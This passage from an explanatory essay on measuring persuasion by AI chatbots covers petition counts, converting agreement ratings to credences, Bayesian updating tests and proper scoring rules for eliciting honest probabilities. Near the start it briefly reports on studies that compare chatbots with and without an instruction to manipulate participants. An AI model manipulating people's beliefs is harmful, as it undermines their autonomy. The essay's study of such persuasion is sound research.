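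Each participant saw a petition that matched her final position, but the researchers counted her signature only if the petition also matched the side that the chatbot or the cards had argued for. The count therefore rises when more people end up on that side, even if nobody becomes more willing to sign petitions.

The published figures allow a rough check, assuming that everyone who started neutral or on the argued side finished there. Counting those who flipped as well, about 840 of the 1,219 people who read the cards ended up on that side, and 409 signed, or 49% of the 840. For the chatbot without an instruction to manipulate, about 916 of 1,192 people ended up on the argued side and 462 signed, or 50% of the 916. So this chatbot apparently brought more people over to its side, but people on that side signed at about the same rate as in the card group. The extra signatures therefore give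 little evidence of a change beyond the one already recorded in the ratings.

Attitudes and actions can also diverge. In the policy and health experiments, participants in India were more likely than those in the other two countries to take the actions on offer, but less likely to have strengthened their views. In their second study, Costello and colleagues asked about intentions instead of offering real choices, and found that intentions partly matched attitudes. After the conversation, participants were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory and to argue with people who believed it. Their intention to join a protest supporting the theory did not fall significantly, perhaps because few had wanted to join one before the conversation.

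An action shows at most that a person's credence was high enough, given everything else she cared about. The bonus in the finance experiments is a precise example. British and American participants received an extra £1 or $1, which they could keep or stake on the portfolio they had just chosen. The researchers told them that the outcome would depend on a replay of historical market data. A return above 5% would double the stake, a loss of more than 5% would halve it, and anything in between would leave it unchanged.

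Write *g* for a participant's credence that her portfolio will gain more than 5%, *d* for her credence that it will lose more than 5%, and *s* for her credence in a result between the two. If she stakes 1, she expects to end with

2g + s + 0.5d

Because the three credences add up to 1, this exceeds 1 whenever *g* is more than half of *d*. If she rules out a result in the middle, she should stake the bonus if her credence in a gain is above 1/3. Someone who thinks a loss almost twice as likely as a gain can therefore rationally stake the bonus, and her choice looks the same as that of someone sure of a gain. A participant who dislikes risk needs a higher credence, so refusing doesn't show that she expects a loss.

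The rule also treats the two funds differently. At the advertised returns, a portfolio entirely in the steady fund would gain 8% in a good year, which doubles the stake, and lose 2% in a bad year, which leaves the stake unchanged, so the participant could gain but not lose. If the risky fund makes up more than about 13% of the portfolio, the portfolio loses more than 5% in a bad year, which halves the stake. A chatbot that changed someone's portfolio also changed the gamble she faced, so her decision to stake the bonus can't be read as a measure of her confidence in the chatbot's advice.

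The other actions are even weaker evidence of credence. A donor to a campaign against facial recognition may be sure that the technology leads to wrongful arrests, or she may think this unlikely but bad enough to justify giving a dollar. She may also want to act consistently with the position she has just stated. Someone who shares her opinion may keep the bonus because he needs the money or doubts that the campaign will achieve anything.

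Akbulut and colleagues describe their experiment as incentive-compatible because the decisions appeared to have real consequences. Such consequences give participants a reason to take the petition or the stake seriously, but not to report a credence honestly. Even in the finance experiments, participants learned about the stake only after the researchers had locked their final portfolios.

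## Converting agreement ratings into probabilities

The simplest way to turn an agreement rating into a credence is to divide it by 100. If the tram resident marks 70 for statement A, the traffic prediction, a researcher enters 0.70 in Bayes' rule. This works only if her mark depends on her credence and nothing else, and if her reporting function is the straight line

mark = 100 × credence

both before and after the conversation. The statement must also be one that can turn out true or false, which rules out statement B.

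### PersuasionTrace

Moore and colleagues treat agreement ratings as probabilities in PersuasionTrace, a platform that records how people's answers change during a conversation. They analysed 255 conversations with GPT-5, each with a different person in the United States. Participants answered "How much do you agree with the proposition shown?" on a scale from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after every message from the chatbot, and at the end. The instructions described this rating as how much they "support" the proposition.

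| Group | People | What they rated and discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32 | A debate topic, such as "Social media are making people stupid" |
| Personal | 106 | A decision in their own life, such as leaving a job for a less stressful one |
| Audio | 24 | A debate topic, discussed aloud |
| Related beliefs | 84 | The social media statement, with extra questions about connected beliefs |
| Control | 9 | They rated a debate topic but discussed something unrelated |

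Ratings moved towards the chatbot's side significantly more in the first three groups than in the control group, although the control group had only nine people. In the related-beliefs group, 44 people barely changed their rating. The other 40 shifted a long way early on and then moved partly back. The study could detect this because it asked people for a rating after every message, rather than only twice.

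The researchers then built a simulated participant. For each of 27 debate topics, a language model proposed related beliefs, such as "short videos reduce attention span," and linked them with arrows to form a network. A second language model scored every combination of true and false answers, and the researchers calculated the network's probabilities from those scores. The probabilities linking one belief to another therefore come from a language model, not from the participants.

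At each turn, the simulator splits the chatbot's message into separate claims, updates the network, and writes a reply. For the update, it gives each claim a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how well it supports the chatbot's side, a relevance *r* to a particular belief, and a force φ that depends on whether this simulated person responds to logic, emotion or authority. It then calculates

f = (φ/3) × r

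u = 2(s − 0.5)

likelihood ratio = 1 + f × u if u is positive, and 1/(1 + f × |u|) if u is negative

A relevant claim with φ = 1.5, r = 1 and s = 0.9 gets a ratio of 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, which moves a belief from 0.50 to 0.58. The simulator uses this number as the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, but nobody has estimated how probable the claim would be if the belief were true or if it were false. The simulator also treats a touching story as strong evidence for a simulated person who responds only to emotion.

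A language model scored the simulated conversations at 81.3 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80.0 for real conversations and about 64 for conversations in which ordinary language models played the participant. In a second test, the researchers started each simulator from a real participant's ratings of the social media statement and the connected beliefs, then compared the results with the answers of people who had started from similar ratings. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

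| Predictor | Average error |
|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.1429 |
| Language model that could read the network | 0.1450 |
| Language model alone | 0.1454 |
| Another participant with similar first ratings | 0.1507 |

The network did better by about a fifth of a point on the 100-point scale, which Moore and colleagues call a pilot signal. Even a much larger margin would have been little evidence that the conversion is valid, because the simulator starts from ratings and predicts ratings. A good fit shows that its equations can reproduce how ratings change, and they could do this equally well if the ratings measured how much people disliked social media rather than their credences.

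Moore and colleagues acknowledge that most of their statements are subjective, so there is no correct belief to compare answers with and no easy way to reward accuracy. They also warn that asking people repeatedly may change their answers, and that their simulator leaves out influences such as trust and threats to a person's identity.

### One shift and three verdicts

Even if a resident's agreement ratings expressed only her credence, we would still need to know how she maps credences to ratings (her reporting function), because the evidence needed to shift a probability by a given amount depends on where it starts. Moving from 50% to 60% takes a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but moving from 85% to 95% takes about 3.35.

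If a respondent moves her mark from 50 to 60 after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, whether she reacted too little or too much depends on how her marks relate to her credences. If her marks are her credences, her odds rose from 1 to 1.5 when they should have risen to 2, so she reacted too little. But some people avoid the ends of a scale. If the log-odds of her credence are twice the log-odds of her mark, then 60 stands for odds of 1.5² = 2.25, and she reacted too much.

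More generally, suppose the log-odds of her credence are *k* times the log-odds of her mark. A mark of 50 then means a credence of 0.50 for any *k*, but a mark of 60 means odds of 1.5 to the power *k*.

| k | Credence behind a mark of 60 | Likelihood ratio she acted on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.5 | Reacted too little |
| 1.71 | 0.67 | 2 | Followed Bayes' rule |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2.25 | Reacted too much |

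More data of the same kind won't settle the matter. Let α be the weight she gives to evidence, so that α = 1 means she follows Bayes' rule. The shift in her credence's log-odds is α × ln(likelihood ratio), and the shift in her mark's log-odds is

(α/k) × ln(likelihood ratio)

In the example, α/k is ln 1.5 / ln 2, or about 0.58. An experiment with a million residents like her would give a very precise estimate of this ratio but would not determine α.

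To help check whether a respondent's marks equal her credences, the researcher could ask how far she agrees that traffic will fall by less than 10%, by between 10% and 20%, and by more than 20%. If her credences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and *k* is 2, she will mark about 50, 40 and 33, which add up to 123. Marks that equalled her credences would add up to 100. Asking only about a statement and its denial is not enough, because credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would give marks of 60 and 40, which add up to 100 even though neither mark equals the corresponding credence.

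This check assumes that her credences are coherent. A total of 123 could also mean that her marks are accurate but her credences break the rules of probability. The check is still a better test of the conversion than the simulator's fit, because it can fail when the marks don't behave like probabilities.

### Conclusions that don't depend on the shape

Some conclusions require only that a resident's reporting function is increasing and stays the same, so that a higher credence always gets a higher mark. If her mark for statement A rises, her credence has risen. If she uses the scale in the same way for two predictions, she thinks the one with the higher mark is more probable. A researcher can also tell which of two messages would move her further from the same starting point. But the researcher can't tell from the marks how far the resident moved, whether she moved further than someone who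 started elsewhere, or whether she departed from Bayes' rule.

The average rating can even rise while the average credence falls. Suppose two residents both mark 70, and after talking to a chatbot one becomes surer and moves to 95, while the other becomes less sure and drops to 50. Their average rating rises from 70 to 72.5. If *k* is 2, their average credence falls from 0.84 to 0.75, because moving from 70 to 95 adds only 0.15 to the first resident's credence, while moving from 70 to 50 takes 0.34 from the second's. We can be sure that the average credence rose if, for every mark on the scale, the share of people above it stayed the same or grew, and grew for at least some marks. Researchers could make this possible to check by publishing the whole distribution of ratings as well as the mean.

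One test of Bayes' rule also works without converting ratings into probabilities. The order in which evidence arrives should not affect a person's final credence, because multiplying the same likelihood ratios in a different order gives the same product. The final agreement rating should therefore be the same too, whatever function maps credences to ratings.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, applied this idea to real American ballot propositions. In their first study, participants learned which party's politicians supported a proposition either before or after reading reasons for or against it. The order made no detectable difference. The second study assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposition were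 about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against it. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%.

Participants in both studies reported how they would vote rather than their credences. The reasoning still holds if their votes depended on their credences in a fixed way. However, passing the test proves less than failing it, because someone who squares every likelihood ratio overreacts to all the evidence but still reaches the same credence whatever order the evidence comes in.

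### Grether's regression

Economists who want to measure the size of people's errors give them evidence of known strength. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) describes the standard task, which uses two boxes of red and blue balls. A computer picks a box at random, draws a ball from it and shows participants the colour. Participants then state the probability that the ball came from the left box, and a payment rule rewards honest answers.

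If the computer picks the left box with probability 0.3, and 80% of the balls in the left box and 40% of those in the right box are red, a red ball has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the left box. It raises the odds on the left box from 3/7 to 6/7, so the correct probability for that box is 6/13, or about 0.46.

In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), Grether's model of systematic errors takes the form

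odds after = (likelihood ratio)^α × (odds before)^β

Taking logarithms turns it into a straight-line equation:

ln(odds after) = α × ln(likelihood ratio) + β × ln(odds before)

With many answers, a researcher can estimate α and β by linear regression. Both are 1 for a person who follows Bayes' rule. A person with α below 1 underreacts to new evidence, and one with β below 1 gives too little weight to prior beliefs, an error called base-rate neglect. Some papers swap the two letters. According to *Belief Bias Identification* (2024), base-rate neglect is the usual finding in this tradition. Earlier work finds underreaction to evidence more often than overreaction, but overreaction was the most frequent pattern in the 2024 paper's own data.

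*Learning Together Slowly* (Hill 2017) applied the method to politics. Hill recruited 990 Americans online and asked them how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that certain factual statements were true, such as that median household income fell by more than 4% during Barack Obama's first term. They then saw four computer messages, each labeling the statement true or false. They knew each message was right three times out of four on average, so a "true" message had a likelihood ratio of (3/4)/(1/4) = 3. Participants could earn more by reporting their credence accurately.

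The weight on the messages was 0.73 and the weight on the previous credence was 0.61. For the income statement, which is true, the average answer rose from 57.8 to 73.5, but someone who started at 57.8 and received three "true" messages and one "false" one should have reached 92.5. Participants gave a weight of 1.06, which is not significantly different from 1, to messages that agreed with their first answer, but only 0.59 to messages that disagreed. Democrats and Republicans still both moved towards the truth.

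We can interpret these weights because Hill measured credences and knew how strong each message was. Had he asked how far people agreed with the statements, and had *k* been 2, the weight on the messages would have been about 0.37 for the same people, and he would have reported that they learned half as much as they did. The weight on the previous credence would have stayed at 0.61, because *k* affects the answers before and after a message equally. A less regular reporting function could distort that weight too.

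The regression is also sensitive to how it treats answers at the ends of the scale, where the odds are 0 or infinite. Hill replaced answers of 0 and 100 with 1 and 99, so a move from 50 to 100 implies a likelihood ratio of 99. If he had replaced 100 with 99.9, the ratio would have been 999.

Random errors in the earlier answer also make people seem to neglect what they believed before. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* corrects for this by using the true prior probability as an instrument, so the regression uses only the part of people's stated priors that the true prior predicts. This works in a laboratory task because the experimenter sets that probability, but no such instrument is available for a claim like "a tram will reduce traffic". Even where an instrument exists, it corrects for random errors but does not change *k*.

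It is also hard to tell from ratings which rule people follow when they depart from Bayes' rule. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had language models play a court that hears evidence from historical London trials, and instructed them to follow various rules, including Grether's and affine distortion. Affine distortion includes conservative updating, which means moving only part of the way to the correct credence.

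Both rules can explain a person who goes from 0.50 to 0.60 on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Under Grether's rule, α is about 0.58. Under affine distortion, she puts a weight of 0.4 on her starting credence and 0.6 on the correct one, 0.67. The rules' predictions differ more when the evidence is strong. With a likelihood ratio of 99, Grether's rule takes her to 0.94 and affine distortion only to 0.79. A researcher who knew her true credence could tell which rule she follows, but could not tell from a mark of 79, because someone who follows Grether's rule and avoids the top of the scale could mark 79 for a credence of 0.94.

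### The dispute over Bayesian voters

Political scientists have long debated whether voters change their opinions as Bayes' rule requires, mostly using much less controlled data than Hill's. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock 2019), a draft of a later book, reviews the dispute. Alan Gerber and Donald Green argued in 1999 that partisans discount bad news about their own side because it conflicts with what they already believe, as a Bayesian might. They pointed out that when the economy changes, the opinions of both parties' supporters move in the same direction.

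Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, disagreed. From surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly, he concluded that party loyalty biases how people see political events. He argued in part that Bayesians who start with different opinions but interpret evidence in the same way should come to agree as it accumulates. He found instead that Democrats and Republicans moved in parallel and stayed as far apart as before.

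Bullock, in *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion* (2009), showed that this prediction also assumes that the thing people are learning about doesn't change. If a party's real merits change over time, its supporters and opponents need not converge. Bullock concluded that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias, and that although most partisans are not Bayesians, their reactions come surprisingly close to the Bayesian ideal.

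Whether two people's beliefs appear to diverge also depends on the scale. Suppose they start with credences of 0.01 and 0.50, and both correctly treat a piece of evidence as having a likelihood ratio of 3. They end at 0.03 and 0.75, so the gap between them grows from 49 to 72 percentage points but stays the same on the log-odds scale. With enough such evidence, both would approach 1, but over a short period, a widening gap in ratings is compatible with perfect updating on shared evidence.

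Coppock goes further than Bullock. He argues that someone following Bayes' rule could show an effect of any size or direction, because the rule doesn't dictate how people should interpret evidence. He imagines climate sceptics with a credence of 0.01 that climate change is real. They think scientists would report warming with probability 0.99 if it were real and 0.98 if it weren't. Under Bayes' rule, such a report raises their credence to only 0.0101. Hill similarly argues that researchers can reconcile any pattern of learning with Bayes' rule unless they measure or assume what people think the evidence means.

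A researcher can partly answer this objection by calculating the rational benchmark from a defensible likelihood ratio instead of the sceptics' own. She would then say that the sceptics updated correctly given an indefensible view of scientists.

Coppock's own experiments support two claims that depend on the scale to different degrees. In one experiment, participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, then rated the idea from 1 to 7. Democrats and Republicans started more than a point apart, and both moved between half a point and a point towards Paul's view. The claim that both groups moved in the same direction requires little more than an increasing reporting function. So does a similar claim in *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020), which reports that unwelcome information did not push people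 in the opposite direction in three experiments.

The claim that both groups moved by about the same amount is less secure, because it assumes that a step from 2 to 3 on the rating scale is as large as a step from 5 to 6. And since a flat tax is a policy, the ratings express attitudes, so no likelihood ratio could show whether either group moved far enough.

### Beliefs about an AI's success rate

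The conversion problem is smaller when people estimate how often something happens. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 Americans work with a simulated AI assistant that was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task. After each trial, they saw whether the assistant had been right and answered "How likely do you think AI is to answer correctly on the next trial?" from 0 to 100.

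The answer has a natural unit, since 60 means six correct answers in ten, and each success or failure bears directly on it. To calculate how far a participant should move, the researchers also needed to know how firmly she held her first opinion. They therefore asked what she would believe if the next answer were right, and what she would believe if it were wrong. They treated her first opinion as if it came from *S* earlier trials. If she starts at *p* and then sees *c* correct and *w* wrong answers, her new credence should be

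(S × p + c) / (S + c + w)

Suppose someone starts at 60 and says she would move to 64 after a correct answer and to 54 after a wrong one. She is behaving as if she had already seen nine trials, because (9 × 0.6 + 1)/10 = 0.64 and (9 × 0.6)/10 = 0.54. If the assistant then gets three answers right and one wrong, she should move to about 65, because (9 × 0.6 + 3)/13 ≈ 0.65.

Participants moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as they should have. The method partly accounts for how they use the scale. A person who reports every change at half its size will also predict half-sized changes, so her first answer will match her benchmark.

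*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that 67.3% of answers were identical to the previous one. When people did change their answer, they moved 0.95 of the correct step. But one reported change can combine several smaller changes in credence, so this doesn't show that people were nearly perfect Bayesians whenever they paid attention. For example, someone whose credence rises by 4 points after each of three successes might leave her answer at 60 twice and then move it to 72, which makes the one visible change look three times too large.

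If a respondent leaves her mark unchanged, her credence may have stayed the same or changed too little for her to bother moving the slider, or she may round her answers (see "How people answer probability questions in practice"). A reporting function can therefore be flat over some ranges of credence, and within those ranges the ratings don't show even the direction of a change.

### Fitted curves, response models and vignettes

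After each trial, Biswas and colleagues also asked participants how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that they trusted the assistant and could rely on it. Pairs of answers like these suggest a remedy for studies that have only agreement ratings. A researcher could ask some people both how far they agree with statement A and how probable they think it is, fit a curve that predicts the second answer from the first, and use the curve to convert everyone else's ratings. A simple version is

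ln(odds of credence) = a + b × ln(odds of mark)

where *b* estimates *k*, and *a* allows for people who mark 50 when they don't think the chances are even.

The curve describes an average, so if one resident who marks 75 has a credence of 0.60 and another has 0.90, the curve may assign 0.75 to both, and the rational benchmark will be wrong for each. People who answer both questions may also repeat their first number in the second answer. And a curve fitted to statements about trams may not suit statements about a president, where party loyalty affects the marks more.

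The harder problem is that a conversation can change the reporting function. Let *g₀* be a resident's reporting function before the conversation and *g₁* the one after it, and let her credence go from *p₀* to *p₁*. The change in her mark is then

[g₁(p₁) − g₁(p₀)] + [g₁(p₀) − g₀(p₀)]

The first bracket is the change in her mark due to her change of mind, and the second is the change due to using the scale differently. If the chatbot makes her fonder of the tram but leaves her credence in statement A at 0.60, her mark might still rise from 60 to 75 because she now agrees more warmly with anything in the tram's favour. The first bracket would then be 0 and the second 15. A curve that correctly converted 60 into 0.60 before the conversation would now convert 75 into 0.75, as if she had accepted evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.

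The researcher can't use the control group to correct for this, because its members never talked to the persuasive chatbot. She could fit a new curve to people who did, but she would have to ask them for probabilities after the conversation. It would be simpler to ask all participants for probabilities in the first place.

Statistical models of survey answers deal with a different difficulty, the uneven spacing of the marks. Moore and colleagues used one to reanalyse 750 debates from an earlier experiment, in which participants had chosen from a few ordered categories of agreement. The model places each person at a point η on a hidden scale and divides that scale with thresholds θ₁, θ₂ and so on:

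ln(odds of answering in category j or lower) = θⱼ − η

Ordinal regression estimates the thresholds between answers from the data, so "agree" need not be halfway between "neutral" and "strongly agree". Item response models do the same for several statements, each with its own thresholds, and estimate a person's position from all her answers.

The log-odds in this equation are the log-odds of choosing a category, not of the statement being true, so a position of 1.10 on the hidden scale doesn't mean a credence of 0.75. The hidden scale also has no natural zero or unit. To turn positions into credences, a researcher would need people whose credences she already knew.

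This method also fails when a conversation changes how people use the response options. Only the difference θⱼ − η affects the answers, so raising a resident's position by 0.5 has the same effect as lowering all her thresholds by 0.5. The model therefore can't distinguish a resident who has changed her mind from one who has become readier to say "agree". The researcher might notice if the thresholds moved for one statement and not for others. But if the chatbot made her readier to agree with every statement about the tram, the model would show a change of opinion.

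Researchers use anchoring vignettes to try to measure the reporting function directly. They describe imaginary people and ask the resident to mark the scale on their behalf. Anna knows only that half of all similar tram lines cut traffic by 10%, and Ben knows only that three quarters did. If the resident marks 55 for Anna and 80 for Ben, those marks presumably stand for credences of 0.50 and 0.75. The resident's own mark of 70 is three fifths of the way from Anna's to Ben's, so linear interpolation gives a credence of 0.65.

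This assumes that the respondent marks the scale for Anna as she would for herself, and that she draws the same conclusion from Anna's information as the researcher does. The first assumption is doubtful for agreement ratings, because the respondent may love or hate the tram while Anna has no feelings about it.

Suppose that she rates herself 80 after the conversation. Based on her earlier ratings of the vignettes, her credence is now 0.75, which implies that she updated by a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. But if she rated Anna and Ben again, she might give them 60 and 90 because she has become more generous with high marks. Her own 80 would then correspond to a credence of 0.67, and the likelihood ratio would be under 1.1.

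Repeating the vignettes after the conversation therefore detects some changes in how she uses the scale, but not a change that applies only to her own answers, such as one caused by a new fondness for the tram. Also, if the chatbot has persuaded her that other cities' results are weak evidence about her own, she may lower her marks for Anna and Ben because she thinks they should be less confident, and the researcher will mistake this for a change in how she uses the scale.

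## Scoring rules that reward honest probability reports

A researcher who asks the tram resident for a probability doesn't have to convert an agreement rating, but the resident may not report her actual credence. If her credence in statement A, the traffic prediction, is 0.7, she loses nothing by saying 90% because she supports the tram, or 50% because she wants to get through the questionnaire. The researcher can give her a reason to say 70% by recording her answer, waiting for the traffic counts, and paying her an amount that depends on both. Not every payment rule works, though, and under one of the most natural she does best by exaggerating.

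### Proper and strictly proper rules

Let *p* be her credence and *r* the probability she reports. A scoring rule pays her S₁(r) if the statement turns out true and S₀(r) if it turns out false, so her expected score is

p × S₁(r) + (1 − p) × S₀(r)

The rule is proper if, whatever her credence p, no report r gives her a higher expected score than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

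A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because a participant earns the same whatever she reports. A rule that awards one point if the outcome she called more likely occurs is also proper but not strictly proper. With a credence of 0.7, she would score as much on average by reporting 0.51 or 0.99 as by reporting 0.7. To learn her credence, the researcher needs a strictly proper rule.

### The quadratic rule

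The rule that experimenters use most, according to Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, goes back to a score that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its simplest form it pays

S₁(r) = 1 − (1 − r)²

S₀(r) = 1 − r²

The resident starts with 1 point and loses the square of the distance between her report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. (Many papers give only the loss, so that a lower score is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes this as the more common convention in recent work.) Her expected score is

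p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p + 2pr − r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on her report. It is 0 if r = p and lowers her score otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper.

| Report, with a credence of 0.7 | Score if A is true | Score if A is false | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
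| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

Schlag and colleagues show that the quadratic rule amounts to a series of small bets. Imagine that the researcher sells tickets to the resident at a price that rises steadily from 0, and that each ticket pays 1 if A is true. She should keep buying until the price reaches her credence, 0.7. If she buys at a steady rate, so that she has 2r tickets when the price reaches r, she has spent r² in total. If she stops there, she ends with 2r − r² if A is true and −r² if it is false. These are the quadratic payments, except that the quadratic rule adds a fixed 1 when A is false, which her report can't affect. Her report is thus the price at which she stops buying, which is the betting price de Finetti used to measure credence.

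### The linear rule

It may seem simpler to pay her *r* if the statement is true and 1 − r if it is false, so that she earns more the closer she comes to the truth. Her expected score is then

p × r + (1 − p)(1 − r) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r

If *p* is above 0.5, her expected score rises with *r*, so she should report 1. If *p* is below 0.5, she should report 0. For example, with a credence of 0.7, she expects a score of 0.58 from honestly reporting 0.7 and 0.70 from reporting 1.

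In a persuasion experiment, this rule could badly distort the measured effect. If a chatbot raised the resident's credence from 0.45 to 0.55, her best report would jump from 0 to 1, and the researcher would record a shift of 100 percentage points instead of 10.

### The logarithmic rule

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and Leonard Savage described in 1971 how to construct them. Take any smooth function G that curves upwards between 0 and 1 (a strictly convex function), write G′ for its slope, and pay

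S₁(r) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S₀(r) = G(r) − rG′(r)

*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) gives a short proof that such a rule is proper. If a respondent believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*, her expected score is G(r) + (p − r)G′(r), which is the height at *p* of the tangent to the curve G at *r*. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at *r*, so her expected score is highest when she reports r = p.

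The function G(r) = 1 − r + r² gives the quadratic rule, and r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r) gives the logarithmic rule, which pays ln r if the statement is true and ln(1 − r) if it is false. The logarithmic payment is negative unless the participant is certain and right, so a researcher would add a fixed sum. The two rules differ most in how much they penalize someone who is confident and wrong.

| Report for a statement that proves false | Quadratic loss | Logarithmic loss |
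|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited |

Under the quadratic rule, she loses the same expected amount, 0.0081, by reporting 0.59 instead of 0.50 as by reporting 0.99 instead of 0.90. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected loss is

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − r)]

which is about 0.016 for the first error and 0.144 for the second. This suits research that relies on likelihood ratios, because the first error multiplies her odds by only 1.4 and the second multiplies them by 11.

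However, nobody can pay an unlimited penalty. A researcher could limit the penalty by accepting only reports between 0.01 and 0.99, but a resident with a credence of 0.999 would have to report 0.99, and the researcher could no longer distinguish her from someone whose credence is 0.99.

### The price of a ten-point error

Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss from misreporting is (r − p)², which is tiny for small errors. An error of 0.1 lowers the expected score by 0.01. If the highest payment is €10, that is a loss of 10 cents, and an error of 0.05 loses 2.5 cents. A resident therefore has little financial reason to decide carefully between 70% and 75%.

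Small rewards for dishonesty can therefore outweigh the payment's incentive for honesty. Suppose the resident likes the tram, and each percentage point by which she overstates her credence gives her satisfaction worth 1 cent. With a top payment of €10, she does best to overstate it by 5 points, since the fifth point lowers her expected payment by 0.9 cents and the sixth would lower it by 1.1. If a chatbot then makes her twice as fond of the tram without changing her credence, she will overstate it by 10 points, and the researcher will mistake the extra 5 points for a change in credence. Raising the top payment to €100 would cut the two overstatements to half a point and one point.

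Switching from the quadratic rule to another proper rule is not a general solution to weak incentives. Schlag and colleagues prove that any other proper rule with the same lowest and highest payments gives weaker incentives around at least some credences.

### Why cautious people report less extreme probabilities

So far we have assumed that the resident cares only about her expected score. Most people also dislike risk, and an honest report of 0.7 is a gamble that pays either 0.91 or 0.51. Reporting a probability closer to 0.5 slightly lowers her expected payment but narrows the gap between the two possible payments.

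To see how far she will go, let u be the utility she gets from a payment and u′ the value to her of a little more money on top of it. Maximising p × u(S₁) + (1 − p) × u(S₀) under the quadratic rule gives

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × [u′(S₁)/u′(S₀)]

The odds she reports are her true odds times the ratio of the value of extra money if A is true to its value if A is false. For someone indifferent to risk, that ratio is 1. A cautious person with a credence above 0.5 reports less than her credence, because she earns more if A is true and so values extra money less in that case.

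If her utility is the square root of the payment, a credence of 0.7 leads to a report of about 0.65. The payments are then 0.88 and 0.57, so her odds are multiplied by √(0.57/0.88), or about 0.81, and fall from 2.33 to 1.88. A credence of 0.9 leads to a report of about 0.83, but a credence of 0.5 is reported accurately. If a conversation took her credence from 0.5 to 0.9, she updated by a likelihood ratio of 9, but her reports imply a ratio of only about 5. A researcher would conclude that she had underreacted to the evidence, even though she had weighed it correctly.

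Smaller payments don't always reduce the distortion, even though people worry less about small sums. With a square-root utility, dividing every payment by 100 divides the utility of both outcomes by 10, so the best report is still 0.65. Armantier and Treich prove that smaller payments reduce the distortion only for people whose relative risk aversion (their caution about gambles that are a given fraction of what they have) increases with the amount. For people whose relative risk aversion decreases, smaller payments increase the distortion.

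A researcher can instead measure the distortion by asking the resident for reports about dice rolls with known probabilities. If the resident reports 0.65 for an event with a probability of 0.7, the researcher interprets a later report of 0.65 for the tram as a credence of 0.7. This method requires many extra questions, and it fails if the resident gives the same report for a range of probabilities.

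### The binarized scoring rule

Another solution is to pay in chances of winning a prize. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, describe a general method, which works as follows for the tram forecast and a prize of €20:

1. The resident reports *r*.
2. The city counts the traffic, which shows whether statement A is true.
3. The researcher calculates her error, which is (1 − r)² if A is true and r² if it is false.
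4. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
5. She wins €20 if her error is smaller than the number, and nothing otherwise.

An error of 0.09 leaves her a 91% chance of winning, because 91% of the possible numbers are larger. In general, her chance of winning is 1 minus her error, which is the quadratic score. Before the traffic count, her overall chance is therefore

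1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

With a credence of 0.7, she has a 79% chance if she is honest and a 78.75% chance if she reports 0.65. She can end up with only €20 or nothing, so there is no middling payment for a cautious person to prefer. Her expected utility is

u(€0) + [u(€20) − u(€0)] × (chance of winning)

and she maximises it by maximising her chance of winning, however she feels about risk. The logarithmic rule can't be converted in this way because its losses have no limit and a probability can't fall below 0.

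The proof assumes that she combines two kinds of uncertainty correctly, recognizing that a 70% credence in a 91% chance and a 30% credence in a 51% chance amount to a 79% chance. In practice, telling people about the incentives can make their reports less honest, as *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* documents (see "How people answer probability questions in practice").

### The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method

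Gary Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a method in 1964 for finding out what something is worth to a person. Later researchers adapted it to credences. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends presenting it as a list of simple choices:

| Row | Tram bet | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €20 if statement A is true | 1% chance of €20 |
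| 2 | €20 if statement A is true | 2% chance of €20 |
| … | … | … |
| 70 | €20 if statement A is true | 70% chance of €20 |
| … | … | … |
| 100 | €20 if statement A is true | 100% chance of €20 |

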